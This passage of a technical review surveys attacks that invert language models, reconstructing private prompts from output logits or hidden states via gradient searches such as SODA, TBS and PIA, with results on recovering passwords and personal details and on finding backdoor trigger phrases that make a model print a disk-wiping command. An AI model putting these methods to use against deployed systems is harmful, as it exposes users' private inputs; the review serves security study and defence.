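Skapars and colleagues tested versions of SODA with parts removed. They used TinyStories-33M and 10,000 inputs of random tokens, 1,000 for each length from one to ten. The search had access to all the logits for a single output token.

| Version | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Full SODA | 79.5% |
| Without decay | 20.0% |
| Without resets | 44.2% |
| With bias correction | 45.5% |
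| Softmax relaxation alone | 23.4% |
| Search over free embedding vectors | 24.6% |

The last two figures each have an error margin of 0.8 points, so their ranges overlap. Replacing free vectors with softmax weights therefore brought no gain by itself. Skapars and colleagues conclude that the relaxation helps only because it makes the other three components possible.

The experiment doesn't fully establish that. Resets and the missing bias correction would work equally well on free vectors, but the paper doesn't report an embedding search with either. Only decay depends on the relaxation in an obvious way, because it pulls token logits towards equal weights, whereas it would pull free vectors towards the origin, which has no such meaning. The embedding search also stops as soon as the free vectors reproduce the target logits, and only then rounds them to tokens. Some of its failures may therefore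 come from stopping at vectors that didn't correspond to the right tokens.

Decay makes the largest difference. Without it, SODA does slightly worse than the relaxation alone, even with the resets and larger steps. A likely reason is that larger steps widen the gaps between logits faster, and nothing narrows them again.

Removing the resets hurts performance about as much as restoring the bias correction, and both changes make the steps smaller. Without resets, the extra step size shrinks until steps are only 1.04 times the nominal size after 500 steps, while bias correction prevents the extra size from appearing at all. The published settings for embedding search use the same learning rate as SODA, 0.065. If the other reduced versions also used this rate, raising it might recover some of their lost performance.

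The 23.4% for the relaxation alone is also compatible with Token Selection's zero on longer prompts. A method that solved every input of one or two tokens, a third of those with three, and none of the longer ones would score 23.3%. The total failure at the first layer is harder to explain by prompt length, because the first row in a full grid of hidden states depends on only one token, and SODA recovered every one-token input to TinyStories-33M.

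### Length, model and text

The share of inputs that SODA recovered exactly falls as the inputs get longer, at very different rates for different models. Skapars and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model in this table. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens for TinyStories-33M and the GPT-2 models, and 151,936 for the Qwen models.

| Input length | TinyStories-33M | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
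|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 2 tokens | 100.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 tokens | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 93.2% | 93.8% |
| 4 tokens | 99.4% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 87.2% | 74.1% |
| 5 tokens | 98.5% | 93.7% | 92.2% | 67.4% | 42.4% |

GPT-2 XL has almost 18 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, but their results are similar. Skapars and colleagues consider vocabulary size a better predictor than model size. It can't be the only factor, since the two Qwen models have the same vocabulary and differ by 25 points at five tokens. The comparison covers only two model families, so other differences between GPT-2 and Qwen could also explain part of the gap between them.

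On TinyStories-33M, SODA's recovery rate averaged 99.6% across input lengths of one to five tokens. The overall rate of 79.5% implies that it recovered about 59% of inputs with six to ten tokens. Longer inputs often took thousands of steps before the first successes appeared, and the success rate was still rising with more steps. SODA still examines only a tiny part of the search space. It always found the right two-token input in fewer than 1,000 steps, while testing 100,000 such inputs one by one would cover 0.004% of the possibilities.

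The first and last tokens were the easiest to recover, and most of the errors were in the middle. The last token was probably easy because it has the strongest influence on the output logits. Skapars and colleagues have no explanation for the first token, though they saw the same pattern with other search methods.

Ordinary text was easier to recover than random tokens. The second column of figures gives the results when Skapars and colleagues added a fluency penalty, which favours text to which the model assigns high probability.

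| Input text | Exact match | With fluency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 79.5% | 75.3% |
| Reddit comments | 87.6% | 88.7% |
| Children's stories | 95.7% | 98.1% |

TinyStories-33M was trained on children's stories, and Skapars and colleagues suggest that its output logits retain more information about inputs of that kind. The fluency penalty helped a little on these inputs but did harm on random tokens, where it steered the search away from the answer.

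SODA recovered some longer passages when run from 100 starting points in parallel, up to 17 tokens from the stories and 13 from Reddit. These are individual successes, so they don't establish a recovery rate. Another test used a copy of Pythia-1.4B that competition organisers had trained to respond to hidden trigger phrases with harmful output. Given the output logits, SODA found some of the exact triggers in under 1,000 steps. One was "older filter then brands external", which made the model print a command that overwrites a disk.

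### How many logits the search needs

Many services return only the generated text, or the text and a few of the highest logits. To measure the effect, Skapars and colleagues gave SODA less information about inputs of one to three random tokens and limited it to 1,000 steps. The table shows the exact match rate.

| Logits per output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
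| None, text only | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Top 1 | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| Top 10 | 34.7% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| Top 100 | 91.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

A hundred logits for one output token were more useful than one logit for each of a hundred output tokens. When the search already had every logit, adding output tokens lowered the success rate. One token's logits were enough to identify these short inputs, so the extra tokens may only have made the loss harder to minimise in 1,000 steps.

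From 25 tokens of output text alone, SODA recovered 3.6% of the full set of one- to ten-token inputs. Hiding the logits is therefore an effective but incomplete protection against this search.

### Other ways of searching

Several alternatives to SODA swap whole tokens. The best known is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to pick promising substitutions, tests hundreds of them, and keeps the best. On the 10,000 random inputs, GCG recovered 11.8% exactly and put 29.1% of tokens in the right place. SODA recovered 79.5% of the inputs exactly and put 83.8% of tokens in the right place, so it usually recovered either the whole input or very little of it.

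GCG and SODA used similar amounts of compute. GCG's 700 rounds of 700 candidates need about 490,000 runs of the model. SODA's 100,000 steps need 200,000 runs and 100,000 backward passes, each of which typically takes about as much compute as two runs. A trained inversion network, which works without the model's weights, recovered only 3.9% of the random inputs.

ARCA also swaps tokens but works through the positions from left to right, averaging gradients over a few random substitutions. PEZ and PIA search over free embedding vectors. PEZ rounds them to real tokens at every step and computes the gradient at those tokens, while PIA penalises vectors that are far from any token and tries nearby substitutes at the end. Skapars and colleagues compared all these methods by counting the tokens each put in the right position, using synthetic texts of 15 to 25 tokens containing invented names, passwords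 and other personal details.

| Method | Correct tokens, out of 97,500 | Correct private tokens, out of 20,272 |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 2,399 | 139 |
| GCG | 669 | 29 |
| PEZ | 563 | 54 |
| Trained network | 171 | 4 |
| ARCA | 58 | 13 |
| PIA | 3 | 2 |

SODA scores far higher than the other methods, but it got only 2.5% of the tokens right and recovered none of the texts in full. Its 139 private tokens include nine from passwords. Skapars and colleagues conclude from the comparison with GCG that a continuous search works better than one that moves from text to text. The poor results of PEZ and PIA show that a continuous search isn't enough by itself. PIA's near-zero score is also partly due to the unfamiliar task, since its designers built it for hidden states, not output logits.

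### False positives

A text that reproduces the target is useful evidence of the original input only if other texts don't reproduce it too. When the target is output text without logits, many other texts can. With one output token and no logits, 98.2% of the inputs SODA reported as solutions were wrong. The rate fell to 15.0% with 25 output tokens and to zero with 50. With one output token and only its top logit, 78.6% of the solutions were wrong, but with the top two or more logits, none were. These tests used inputs of up to three tokens, but SODA also reported no wrong solutions on the main test, which used inputs of up to ten.

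Skapars and colleagues then gave SODA the wrong input length. For true and assumed lengths between one and five tokens, it found a matching text only when the assumed length was right. An attacker who doesn't know the length can therefore try each length in turn until a match appears.

SODA produced no false positives, so for the 20.5% of inputs it failed to recover, it ran out of steps without finding any text that matched the logits. These failures are evidence that the search is difficult, not that the logits lack the information needed to identify the input.

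### From output logits to the final hidden state

SODA works from output logits, but a full set of logits contains almost the same information as one hidden state. The model computes the logits as Wh, where h is the final hidden state at the last position and W is the unembedding matrix, with one row per vocabulary item. For GPT-2 this gives 50,257 equations with 768 unknowns. If the columns of W are linearly independent, exactly one h satisfies them, and anyone who has W can calculate it.

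Probabilities contain slightly less information, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Comparing two tokens removes that unknown number:

log pᵢ − log pₖ = (wᵢ − wₖ) · h

Here wᵢ and wₖ are the rows of W for tokens i and k. Nazir and Finlayson use this in a theorem about D-dimensional hidden states. Comparing D tokens with one reference token gives D linear equations, so D + 1 probabilities are enough if the equations are independent. An observer who knows W can solve them for h. Without W, the observer still knows h multiplied by an unknown D × D matrix, which is h up to a linear map.

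For example, suppose h = (2, 1) and the rows of W for tokens A, B and C are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The log of the ratio of A's probability to C's is 2, and the log of the ratio of B's to C's is 1. These are the two entries of h. If B's row were (2, 0), B's log ratio would always be twice A's, so the second entry of h could be anything.

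Near-dependence of this kind occurs in real models. Nazir and Finlayson got better results with a random selection of D + 100 tokens than with the first D in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first D have almost dependent rows. Their compression lost little in practice. An inversion network using the compressed values from one output token of Llama-2 recovered 27.0% of prompts exactly, compared with 26.6% for an earlier network that used all the probabilities.

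In GPT-2 and Llama, a normalisation step between the last layer and W removes the overall scale of the layer's raw output, so the logits determine only the normalised state.

SODA's main experiment is therefore close to inversion from the last position's final hidden state alone, which is the harder of the two hidden-state targets, but its success rates may not hold for hidden states. If the search uses the squared distance between logits, it minimises ‖W(h′ − h)‖², while a search on hidden states would minimise ‖h′ − h‖². Both losses are zero for the same h′, but W stretches some directions more than others, so gradient descent can take a different path.

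As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of SODA's optimiser on hidden states, although this would only require changing the distance in step 2. Słowikowski and Majewski do something similar, but they search over free embedding vectors. They found that with plain Adam, an early jump in the loss could send the search in the wrong direction, so they limited the size of the gradients and lowered the learning rate over time, whereas SODA keeps its steps large throughout.

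Denamganaï and Subr (2026), in *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, keep the softmax and compare their method with SODA, but they look for prompts that make a model produce a given text. They add Gumbel noise and use gradient descent to adjust a separate temperature for each position. In their experiments, the earlier Gumbel-softmax attack by Guo and colleagues was inefficient, and they consider its fixed temperature the critical weakness. They accept any prompt that produces the text, so their experiments don't test whether a search can recover the original prompt.

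A full grid of hidden states should be an easier target for SODA than one token's logits, because the search can work on one position at a time. But Llama-3's vocabulary is 2.5 times as large as GPT-2's, and SODA needed different settings for every model. Adding decay and resets to Token Selection at Llama-3's first layer would directly test whether the optimiser caused that failure.

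## Searching over embedding vectors instead of token distributions

An attacker can adjust the input vectors directly, without a token distribution, until the model's hidden states match the observed ones, and then find the tokens that the vectors most resemble. Dong and colleagues built two such attacks, Embedding Recovery (ER) for shallow layers and Token Basis Selection (TBS) for deeper ones. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also penalise vectors that drift away from real tokens and test several candidate tokens at each position.

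In Llama-3-8B, the embedding search adjusts 4,096 numbers per position, whereas the softmax search adjusts more than 120,000 token logits. For a prompt of 4,112 tokens, that makes about 17 million variables instead of more than 500 million. Storing the variables, their gradients and Adam's running averages takes about 0.3 gigabytes for the embedding search and about 8 gigabytes for the softmax search.

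When the search runs over embedding vectors, nothing in the matching loss keeps them near real tokens. How much this matters depends on the target. Llama-3 hidden states at every position supply 4,096 numbers per position, as many as there are unknowns, so the vectors that fit them perfectly are usually isolated points. Ten free vectors in GPT-2 have 7,680 unknowns, but the logits for one output token contain only 768 independent numbers. Many sets of vectors can then reproduce the target without being near the embeddings of any text. Even with as many equations as unknowns, the search can get stuck in local minima, and the loss for a deep network can have many of them.

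### Embedding Recovery

ER works as follows:

1. Set the input vector at every position to zero.
2. Run the vectors through the model up to the chosen layer and measure the mismatch with the observed hidden states, by squared difference or cosine distance.
3. Adjust the vectors with AdamW, by default for 50,000 steps.
4. Go back to the vectors that gave the lowest loss. At each position, choose the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the vector.

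Dong and colleagues found that the optimised vectors grew longer than real token embeddings, which they describe as overfitting and blame for wrong tokens. Length can't be the direct cause, because tokens are selected by cosine similarity, which ignores length. The growth more likely indicates that the vectors have also picked up components in wrong directions.

To keep the vectors similar to real embeddings, they added an optional penalty:

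loss = mismatch + λ · ‖average of φ(v) − average of φ(e)‖

Here v is a random batch of the optimised vectors, e is an equally large batch of real token embeddings, and φ is a neural network with random weights. The penalty compares the network's average outputs for the two batches, using new batches at every step. It therefore acts on the vectors as a group, so one vector can be far from every token embedding as long as the others balance it out. Dong and colleagues set λ to 0 or 0.001, with 0 as the default, so the penalty is not essential to the attack.

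### Token Basis Selection

ER has exploding gradients at deeper layers. Backpropagation multiplies the error by the derivatives of each layer in turn, and the product can become very large. Dong and colleagues measured ER gradients with a length of about 10¹² at layer 8 of Llama-2-7B. They argue that with gradients this large, the search ends in a local minimum where the vectors don't resemble real tokens.

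TBS adjusts a list z of 4,096 numbers at each position, from which it computes the input vector:

v = (5/π) · arctan(zB)

B is a fixed matrix with 4,096 rows, each a direction at right angles to all the others. Multiplying z by B sums these directions, weighted by the entries of z, and the arctangent then limits each entry of the result. The matrix comes from a singular value decomposition of the embedding matrix, which finds the directions along which the token embeddings extend furthest. Dong and colleagues call these directions the singular basis, but by default they use the transposed matrix, which they call the unbiased basis because the token embeddings are spread more evenly over its directions. The search starts with every entry of z at 1/4,096 and, like ER, chooses tokens by cosine similarity at the end.

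TBS searches over weights on basis directions that aren't tokens, and the weights can be negative, so it doesn't choose among tokens during the search, despite its name. It has as many variables as ER, so the number of variables can't explain why TBS does better at deep layers. The arctangent is also a loose restriction. It keeps each entry of the vector between −2.5 and 2.5, and 2.5 is a hundred times the standard deviation that Qu and colleagues give for the embedding entries in Llama-7B (0.025).

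With TBS, gradients were about as large at deep layers as at shallow ones. TBS must achieve this by avoiding the regions where gradients explode, rather than by shrinking the gradients there. Dong and colleagues instead credit the chain rule, which multiplies the gradient by (5/π)/(1 + u²), where u is an entry of zB. This factor shrinks as u grows, but it is about 1.6 when u is small, and u would have to exceed a million to cancel a gradient of 10¹². The change of basis doesn't shrink gradients either, because the new directions are at right angles to each other, which leaves a gradient's length unchanged.

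ER's starting point may explain part of the difference. Each Llama layer divides its input by the input's own size plus a tiny constant, and the layers have no bias terms. If every input vector is zero, every hidden state is zero too, so only the tiny constant remains in the divisor and each division greatly magnifies the gradient. A net factor of 32 per layer would be enough to reach 10¹² after eight layers. TBS starts from small non-zero vectors, so the early layers soon produce hidden states of a more normal size. In GPT-2, which adds position vectors to its input and has bias terms, Słowikowski and Majewski found that starting from zero worked about as well as starting from a random token's embedding, and better than starting from random Gaussian numbers. Starting ER from small non-zero vectors on Llama would test this explanation.

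### Results by depth and length

Dong and colleagues tested both attacks on the 479 short prompts that had defeated the softmax search, using hidden states from the 32-layer Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Layer | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax search | 2 | 0% | 0 |
| ER | 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| ER | 8 | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| TBS | 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| TBS | 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| TBS | 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
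| TBS | 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

At layer 8, ER still recovered most tokens but rarely a whole prompt, because almost every recovered text contained a few wrong tokens. In one case, it recovered the date "2/2/2017" with the Swedish word for "two" in it. TBS had a lower token F1 at the same layer but recovered eight times as many prompts exactly, so its errors were concentrated in fewer prompts. By layer 16, ER barely worked, with a token F1 of 7.6 on a sample of 200 prompts.

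The TBS results don't get steadily worse with depth. Exact match is higher at layer 16 than at layer 24, but token F1 is lower. Many of the failed texts at layer 16 contained Russian and Korean tokens in place of English words. The search there stopped improving after 20,000 steps, compared with 30,000 at layer 24, and a lower learning rate didn't help. Dong and colleagues have no firm explanation. Since every later hidden state is computed from the earlier ones, layer 24 can't contain information about the prompt that layer 16 lacks, so the lower token F1 at layer 16 must come from the search.

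The long-prompt tests used layer 16 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the 25 longest texts from each of four datasets. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and cosine distance, TBS reached an average token F1 of 97.9 on mental-health questions, 96.7 on medical questions and between 92 and 95 on two sets of coding problems. It recovered no prompt perfectly. On the longest, a 4,112-token medical question, it reached a token F1 of 86.88 and a semantic similarity of 95.19 out of 100. The patient's account is readable throughout, but the reconstruction has wrong word forms, such as "gave" for "given", and stray fragments of Turkish, Chinese and computer code.

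These scores are much higher than those for short prompts at the same layer of Llama-2, but that doesn't mean long prompts are easier to recover, because Dong and colleagues also changed the model, the texts and the distance measure, and lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001. The learning rate alone can ruin a search. At 0.001, the search for one mental-health prompt produced mostly unreadable text.

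Recovery also depends heavily on the model. From layer 14 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, TBS had an exact-match rate of 64% on the long prompts in one coding dataset and 50% in the other, with a token F1 of 99.8 in both. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the exact-match rate on the first dataset was 12.9% and the F1 was 98.9. Dong and colleagues suspect that Qwen's attention layers, which have bias terms, preserve more usable detail than Llama's. Model size was not an obstacle, since token F1 on mental-health prompts was higher for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 (88.3) than for Llama-3-8B at the same learning rate (78.5). The larger model took seven times as long and needed ten times as much memory.

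### The Prompt Inversion Attack

Qu and colleagues designed their attack for collaborative inference. In their main test, four participants split the 80 layers of Llama-65B and the attacker is the last, so the search has to invert 60 layers.

Ideally, the search would penalise the distance between each free vector and the embedding of the true token. The attacker doesn't know that token, but the nearest token can't be further away than the true one. The Prompt Inversion Attack (PIA) therefore penalises the distance to the nearest token:

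loss = ‖F(v) − A‖² + λ · Σᵢ minₜ ‖vᵢ − eₜ‖²

F stands for the layers before the attacker's, A for the observed activations, and eₜ for the embedding of token t. After each step, PIA also resets any entry of a vector that lies outside the range found in the embedding matrix. PIA's penalty acts on each vector separately, unlike Dong and colleagues' penalty, but a wrong token satisfies it as well as the right one. In Qu and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose and then fell as λ increased. They attribute the fall to the penalty dominating the early steps. Their default λ is 0.1, although these tests only went up to 0.01.

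PIA then fixes the tokens one at a time from left to right. At each position it collects the ten tokens nearest to the optimised vector and the ten most likely to follow the text recovered so far, according to a separate language model, Llama-7B. It runs each candidate through the 60 layers and keeps the one whose activation is closest to the observed value. This relies on Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that, once the preceding tokens are known, the hidden state almost surely identifies the next one. PIA tests at most 20 candidates per position instead of all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

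On 150 airline reviews, PIA put 88.4% of tokens in the right place, compared with 22.8% for the better of two trained inversion networks and 0.4% for the softmax search. PIA's accuracy fell only from 93.2% after 16 layers to 87.5% after 64. On the same reviews, its accuracy was 92.8% for Llama-2-70B and 88.9% for OPT-66B. For Llama-65B, it was more than 90% on medical and legal texts.

Names and other key terms were harder to recover in the reviews, partly because many consist of several tokens. PIA got 66% of them completely right. In one published example, the only errors are in the first sentence, which contains the flight number and the date, and in the first word of the second. But on the medical and legal texts, PIA recovered more than 95% of key terms.

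Qu and colleagues also measured token accuracy with each part of the attack replaced by a simpler version.

| Search | Nearest token | Candidate test |
|---|---|---|
| Without penalty or limits | 38.5% | 65.1% |
| With penalty and limits | 54.9% | 88.4% |

The penalty and limits add 16 points when PIA takes the nearest token and 23 when it tests candidates. Testing candidates instead of taking the nearest token makes a larger difference, adding 27 points without the penalty and limits and 34 with them.

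Much of the gain from the candidate test comes from the separate language model, Llama-7B. The ten tokens nearest to the vector included the correct one in 69.4% of positions, and adding Llama-7B's suggestions raised this to 89.5%. Those suggestions contained only 30.2% of the correct tokens overall, but about two thirds of those missing from the nearest ten. Qu and colleagues explain that words such as "of" and punctuation marks are easily confused in the embedding space but often predictable from context. When the correct token was among the candidates, the activation test picked it 99.2% of the time.

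ER, TBS and the basic version of PIA assume that the attacker has the exact weights of the layers. Qu and colleagues also attacked models fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small set of new ones that the attacker doesn't know. They alternated between estimating the prompt and estimating the unknown weights, which kept token accuracy between 85% and 90%. Dong and colleagues had less success when they trained a copy of Llama-3 to imitate an unknown medical model derived from Llama-3. Running TBS on the copy gave a token F1 of at most 43.4 on mental-health prompts, compared with more than 90 for Llama-3 itself.

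### Where the advantage over softmax search comes from

Regularisation can't explain the whole advantage of embedding search over softmax search. Qu and colleagues got 38.5% token accuracy from free vectors with no penalty and the simplest readout, against 0.4% for the softmax search. ER's default settings also omit the penalty. Dong and colleagues tested their penalty and the choice of basis in TBS on long prompts, measuring token F1 for Llama-3-8B.

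| Basis and penalty | Learning rate | Coding problems | Mental-health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, no penalty | 0.0001 | 76.2 | 90.6 |
| Unbiased, with penalty | 0.0001 | 72.5 | 88.9 |
| Singular, no penalty | 0.0001 | 73.9 | 93.3 |
| Unbiased, no penalty | 0.0005 | 49.6 | 78.5 |
| Unbiased, with penalty | 0.0005 | 54.7 | 80.3 |
| Singular, no penalty | 0.0005 | 80.7 | 95.0 |

The penalty helped slightly at the higher learning rate and hurt slightly at the lower one. Changing the basis had a much larger effect. At the higher learning rate, it raised the score by 31 points on coding problems and by 16 on mental-health questions. Both bases have 4,096 directions and can produce exactly the same input vectors, so the change affects only the path of the search. The path differs because AdamW rescales each variable separately, and the variables now correspond to different directions.

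The softmax search may also owe its poor results to the way it moves. Qu and colleagues attribute its failure to vanishing gradients. They model the entries of the embedding matrix as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and prove that with high probability

sum over the vocabulary of |∂L/∂zᵢ| ≤ 4σ · ‖∂L/∂v‖

For Llama-7B, σ is about 0.025 and the length of the gradient on the right is usually at most 5. The left side is then at most 0.5, or an average of about 0.000016 for each of the 32,000 token logits.

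A small gradient is a problem only if the step size doesn't compensate for it. Qu and colleagues' published procedure takes 2,000 plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, and they say they ran the comparison with default settings. If this includes the softmax search, the average logit could move by only about 0.003 over the whole run, whereas at a temperature of 1 a token needs a lead of about 15 to get 99% of the weight. With the same learning rate, a free vector can change each of its entries by about 0.008 in a single step, a third of their typical size. The learning rate therefore suits the search over vectors but is far too small for the softmax search. Adam would largely remove this difference. Dong and colleagues did use AdamW for their softmax search, but with a very low learning rate.

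Skapars and colleagues ran both kinds of search on output logits with the same optimiser and found no advantage for free vectors. Their adaptation of PIA recovered 19.7% of the random inputs exactly, compared with 24.6% for a plain embedding search with Adam, even though PIA's final stage could test almost the entire vocabulary. The two searches differed in optimiser and number of steps, so the lower score doesn't prove that the penalty hurt recovery. Free vectors may still have an advantage on a full grid of hidden states.

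The step limit also matters when searching over free embedding vectors. In Słowikowski and Majewski's tests on GPT-2, raising the limit from 250 to 2,000 steps per token increased the exact-match rate from about 14% to 84%, with the same number of candidate tokens.

Other published comparisons differ in several ways at once. The trained networks in Dong and colleagues' tests recovered 16% to 25% of the short prompts exactly, but they used only output text or logits and had no access to the model's weights. ER's 52.6% came from hidden states at every position, with full access to the model. Qu and colleagues report that PIA reached a token F1 of 95.4 in Song and Raghunathan's setting, where the earlier method scored 49.7. The 49.7 matches the earlier BERT result, which was obtained with a linear map and sparse coding, without the softmax search.

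PIA (88.4%) and the softmax search (0.4%) also choose their final tokens differently. PIA could test 20 candidates per position, including suggestions from another language model, while the softmax search had to take its highest-scoring token. An attacker could apply the same test to the softmax search's ten highest-logit tokens. Doing this with a properly tuned optimiser would show how much of the gap comes from using free vectors.

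## What is lost when the soft input is rounded to tokens

A gradient search ends with weights or vectors, which still have to be turned into text. Two losses describe the effect of this step. The soft loss is the mismatch between the target and the hidden states that the model computes from the soft input. The discrete loss is the mismatch when the model runs on the rounded tokens instead. The rounding gap is the difference between them:

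rounding gap = discrete loss − soft loss

A large positive gap means the soft input fits the target but the rounded tokens do not. A gap near zero doesn't prove success, because if the search has put nearly all the weight on a wrong token, rounding changes almost nothing and both losses stay high. The gap can also be negative when the soft input is close to the right token but hasn't reached it, since rounding then removes the remaining error.

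In inversion, rounding need not lose anything, because the original prompt consists of real tokens and reproduces the target. A positive gap therefore always means that the search stopped at the wrong soft input or that the readout picked the wrong token. In prompt tuning, which looks for an input that makes a model better at a task, some loss can be unavoidable because free vectors can do things that no text can. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, optimised prompts to help GPT-2 Large classify the sentiment of sentences. Free vectors reached an accuracy of 93.4%, real tokens about 88%, and no prompt 80.8%.

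### Readout rules

In the table below, z stands for the token logits at one position, v for the soft embedding or free vector, eᵢ for the embedding of token i, and E for the embedding matrix.

| Readout | Token chosen |
|---|---|
| Argmax of the token logits | largest zᵢ |
| Nearest embedding, ℓ1 | smallest ‖eᵢ − v‖₁ |
| Nearest embedding, ℓ2 | smallest ‖eᵢ − v‖₂ |
| Nearest embedding, cosine | largest eᵢ·v / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖v‖) |
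| Pseudo-inverse | largest entry of E(EᵀE)⁻¹v |

The ℓ1 distance adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. The ℓ2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance, squares the differences before adding them, so one large difference counts for more.

*Sentence Representation with Language Models* uses the pseudo-inverse, which gives the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that produce an embedding. These weights can be negative and need not add up to one. The method first subtracts GPT-2's position vector and then takes the largest weight.

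The formula is a dot product between eᵢ and a rescaled version of v. The rescaling gives more influence to directions in which the token embeddings vary little. Like any dot product, it favours tokens with long vectors, with length measured after the rescaling. In GPT-2, the scores that tokens get from their own embeddings add up to 768, so they average only 0.015.

The lower-ranked entries are often variants of the top-ranked word. In a test on a small invertible network, the highest entries spelled out the prompt "This is a prompt sentence." and the next ones included "this", "Prompt" and "sentences". With a network that couldn't be inverted exactly, the readout got only the first token wrong, returning "this" instead of "This". With a trained GPT-2 layer, even the top five entries were nonsense.

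### A perfect fit that rounds to the wrong token

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with the embeddings a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.5, 0.5). The true token is c, and to keep the arithmetic simple, the model passes its input through unchanged. A softmax search that puts half the weight on a and half on b gets

v = 0.5 · (1, 0) + 0.5 · (0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

This is the embedding of c, so the soft loss is zero. But the argmax readout returns whichever of a and b has the slightly higher logit. Both are at a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from the target, so the rounding gap is 0.5. Running the search longer wouldn't help, because the gradient is zero at a perfect fit.

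Choosing the nearest embedding gives c under all three measures. The pseudo-inverse gives each token a score of one third, so the tokens tie. If c were at (0.4, 0.4) instead, the pseudo-inverse would score a and b at 0.30 and c at 0.24, so it would give the wrong token even for c's exact embedding.

Choosing the token with the nearest embedding can therefore work better than argmax, even after a softmax search. Argmax can also work better. Suppose three tokens have embeddings on a line, with the true token at 0 and the others at 0.3 and 1. If an unfinished search puts 60% of the weight on the true token and 40% on the token at 1, the soft embedding is at 0.4. Argmax picks the true token, but the nearest token is the one at 0.3. When the two readouts disagree, running the model once on each answer shows which fits the hidden states better.

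### Many weightings for one embedding

In GPT-2, each position has 50,257 weights. To produce a chosen embedding, they must satisfy 768 equations, one per coordinate, plus another because they must add up to one. The solutions form a space of at least 50,257 − 769 = 49,488 dimensions.

The weights must also be non-negative, and how much this narrows the choice of weights depends on the embedding. The softmax search usually starts from equal weights over the whole vocabulary, which produce an embedding in the interior of the convex hull. These weights are all positive, so they stay positive under small changes in any of the 49,488 directions that leave the embedding unchanged.

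When a token c has its embedding at a corner of the hull, the only mixture that reproduces that embedding puts all its weight on c. If some mixture reproduced it with a weight p below one on c, then removing c and dividing the other weights by 1 − p would give an average of other tokens that equals c's embedding. A corner is by definition not an average of other points in the hull, so p must be one.

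Research on output logits, which are dot products between token vectors and the final hidden state, helps estimate how many tokens are corners. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved in *Stolen Probability* that a token inside the hull can never get the highest logit, because every hidden state gives some other token a higher one. They then searched for such tokens in small recurrent models. With 50 numbers per vector, their method labelled 6,155 words as interior in one model and 4,631 in another. With 200 numbers, the counts were 2,064 and 2,009. These counts are rough, since the method was approximate and the researchers set its threshold to label at least 1,000 words as interior in each model.

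An exact test later gave a much more favourable result for larger models. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) took each token and searched for a hidden state that ranks it first, starting from the token's own vector. If another token ranked first, they reflected the state across the boundary between the two tokens and tried again, up to 2,500 times. If this search failed, they used linear programming to determine whether such a state existed.

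For every token in GPT-2 and in six versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a search found a hidden state that ranks that token first. The search averaged fewer than 1.2 steps per token. Of 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could never rank first, mostly rare fragments. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more transformers and found no such tokens.

These tests concern the output vectors, which in GPT-2 are also the input embeddings. If a state ranks a token above all others, that token's embedding extends furthest in the state's direction, so it is a corner of the convex hull of the embeddings. Each token's embedding in GPT-2 can therefore be produced by only one weighting, and the exact version of the three-token example cannot occur there. Llama-3-8B has separate tables for input and output, so its input embeddings would need their own test.

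Uniqueness helps only if the search gets close enough to the right embedding. Suppose that along some direction of length one, c leads every other token by at least m. Each other token in a mixture then falls short of c by at least m. If c has weight p, the mixture as a whole falls short by at least (1 − p) · m. This can't exceed the distance d between the soft embedding and c's embedding, so

p ≥ 1 − d/m

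If d is less than half of m, c has more than half the weight, so the argmax readout is right. Otherwise it may be wrong. Moving c in the example to (0.51, 0.51) makes it a corner, but m is only 0.014. Equal weights on a and b now give a soft loss of 0.0002, while the argmax readout still has a discrete loss of 0.5. Grivas and colleagues show that m is above zero for every GPT-2 token, but not how large it is.

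### One rounding per position in GPT-2

Słowikowski and Majewski provide the most detailed measurements of what happens at rounding. They round free embedding vectors, however, not softmax logits, so their results say nothing direct about the argmax readout. Their method recovers a prompt from the last-layer hidden states of the smallest GPT-2, one position at a time:

1. Start with a vector of zeros for the current position, and place the tokens recovered so far in front of it.
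2. Adjust the vector for up to K steps, stopping early if the mean squared error falls below 0.0001.
3. List the C tokens whose embeddings are nearest in ℓ1 distance.
4. Run the model on each of them, nearest first, and accept the first one that reproduces the observed hidden state within a set tolerance.
5. If none does, accept the nearest token anyway.

ℓ1 was chosen because, at positions where the method went wrong, it ranked the right token higher than cosine similarity or the dot product did. The comparison didn't include ℓ2.

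The table shows their results for ten-token prompts from Wikipedia and from C4, a large collection of web pages.

| Setting | Text | Steps (K) | Candidates (C) | Prompts | Exact match | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 100 | 10.0% | 11.1 |
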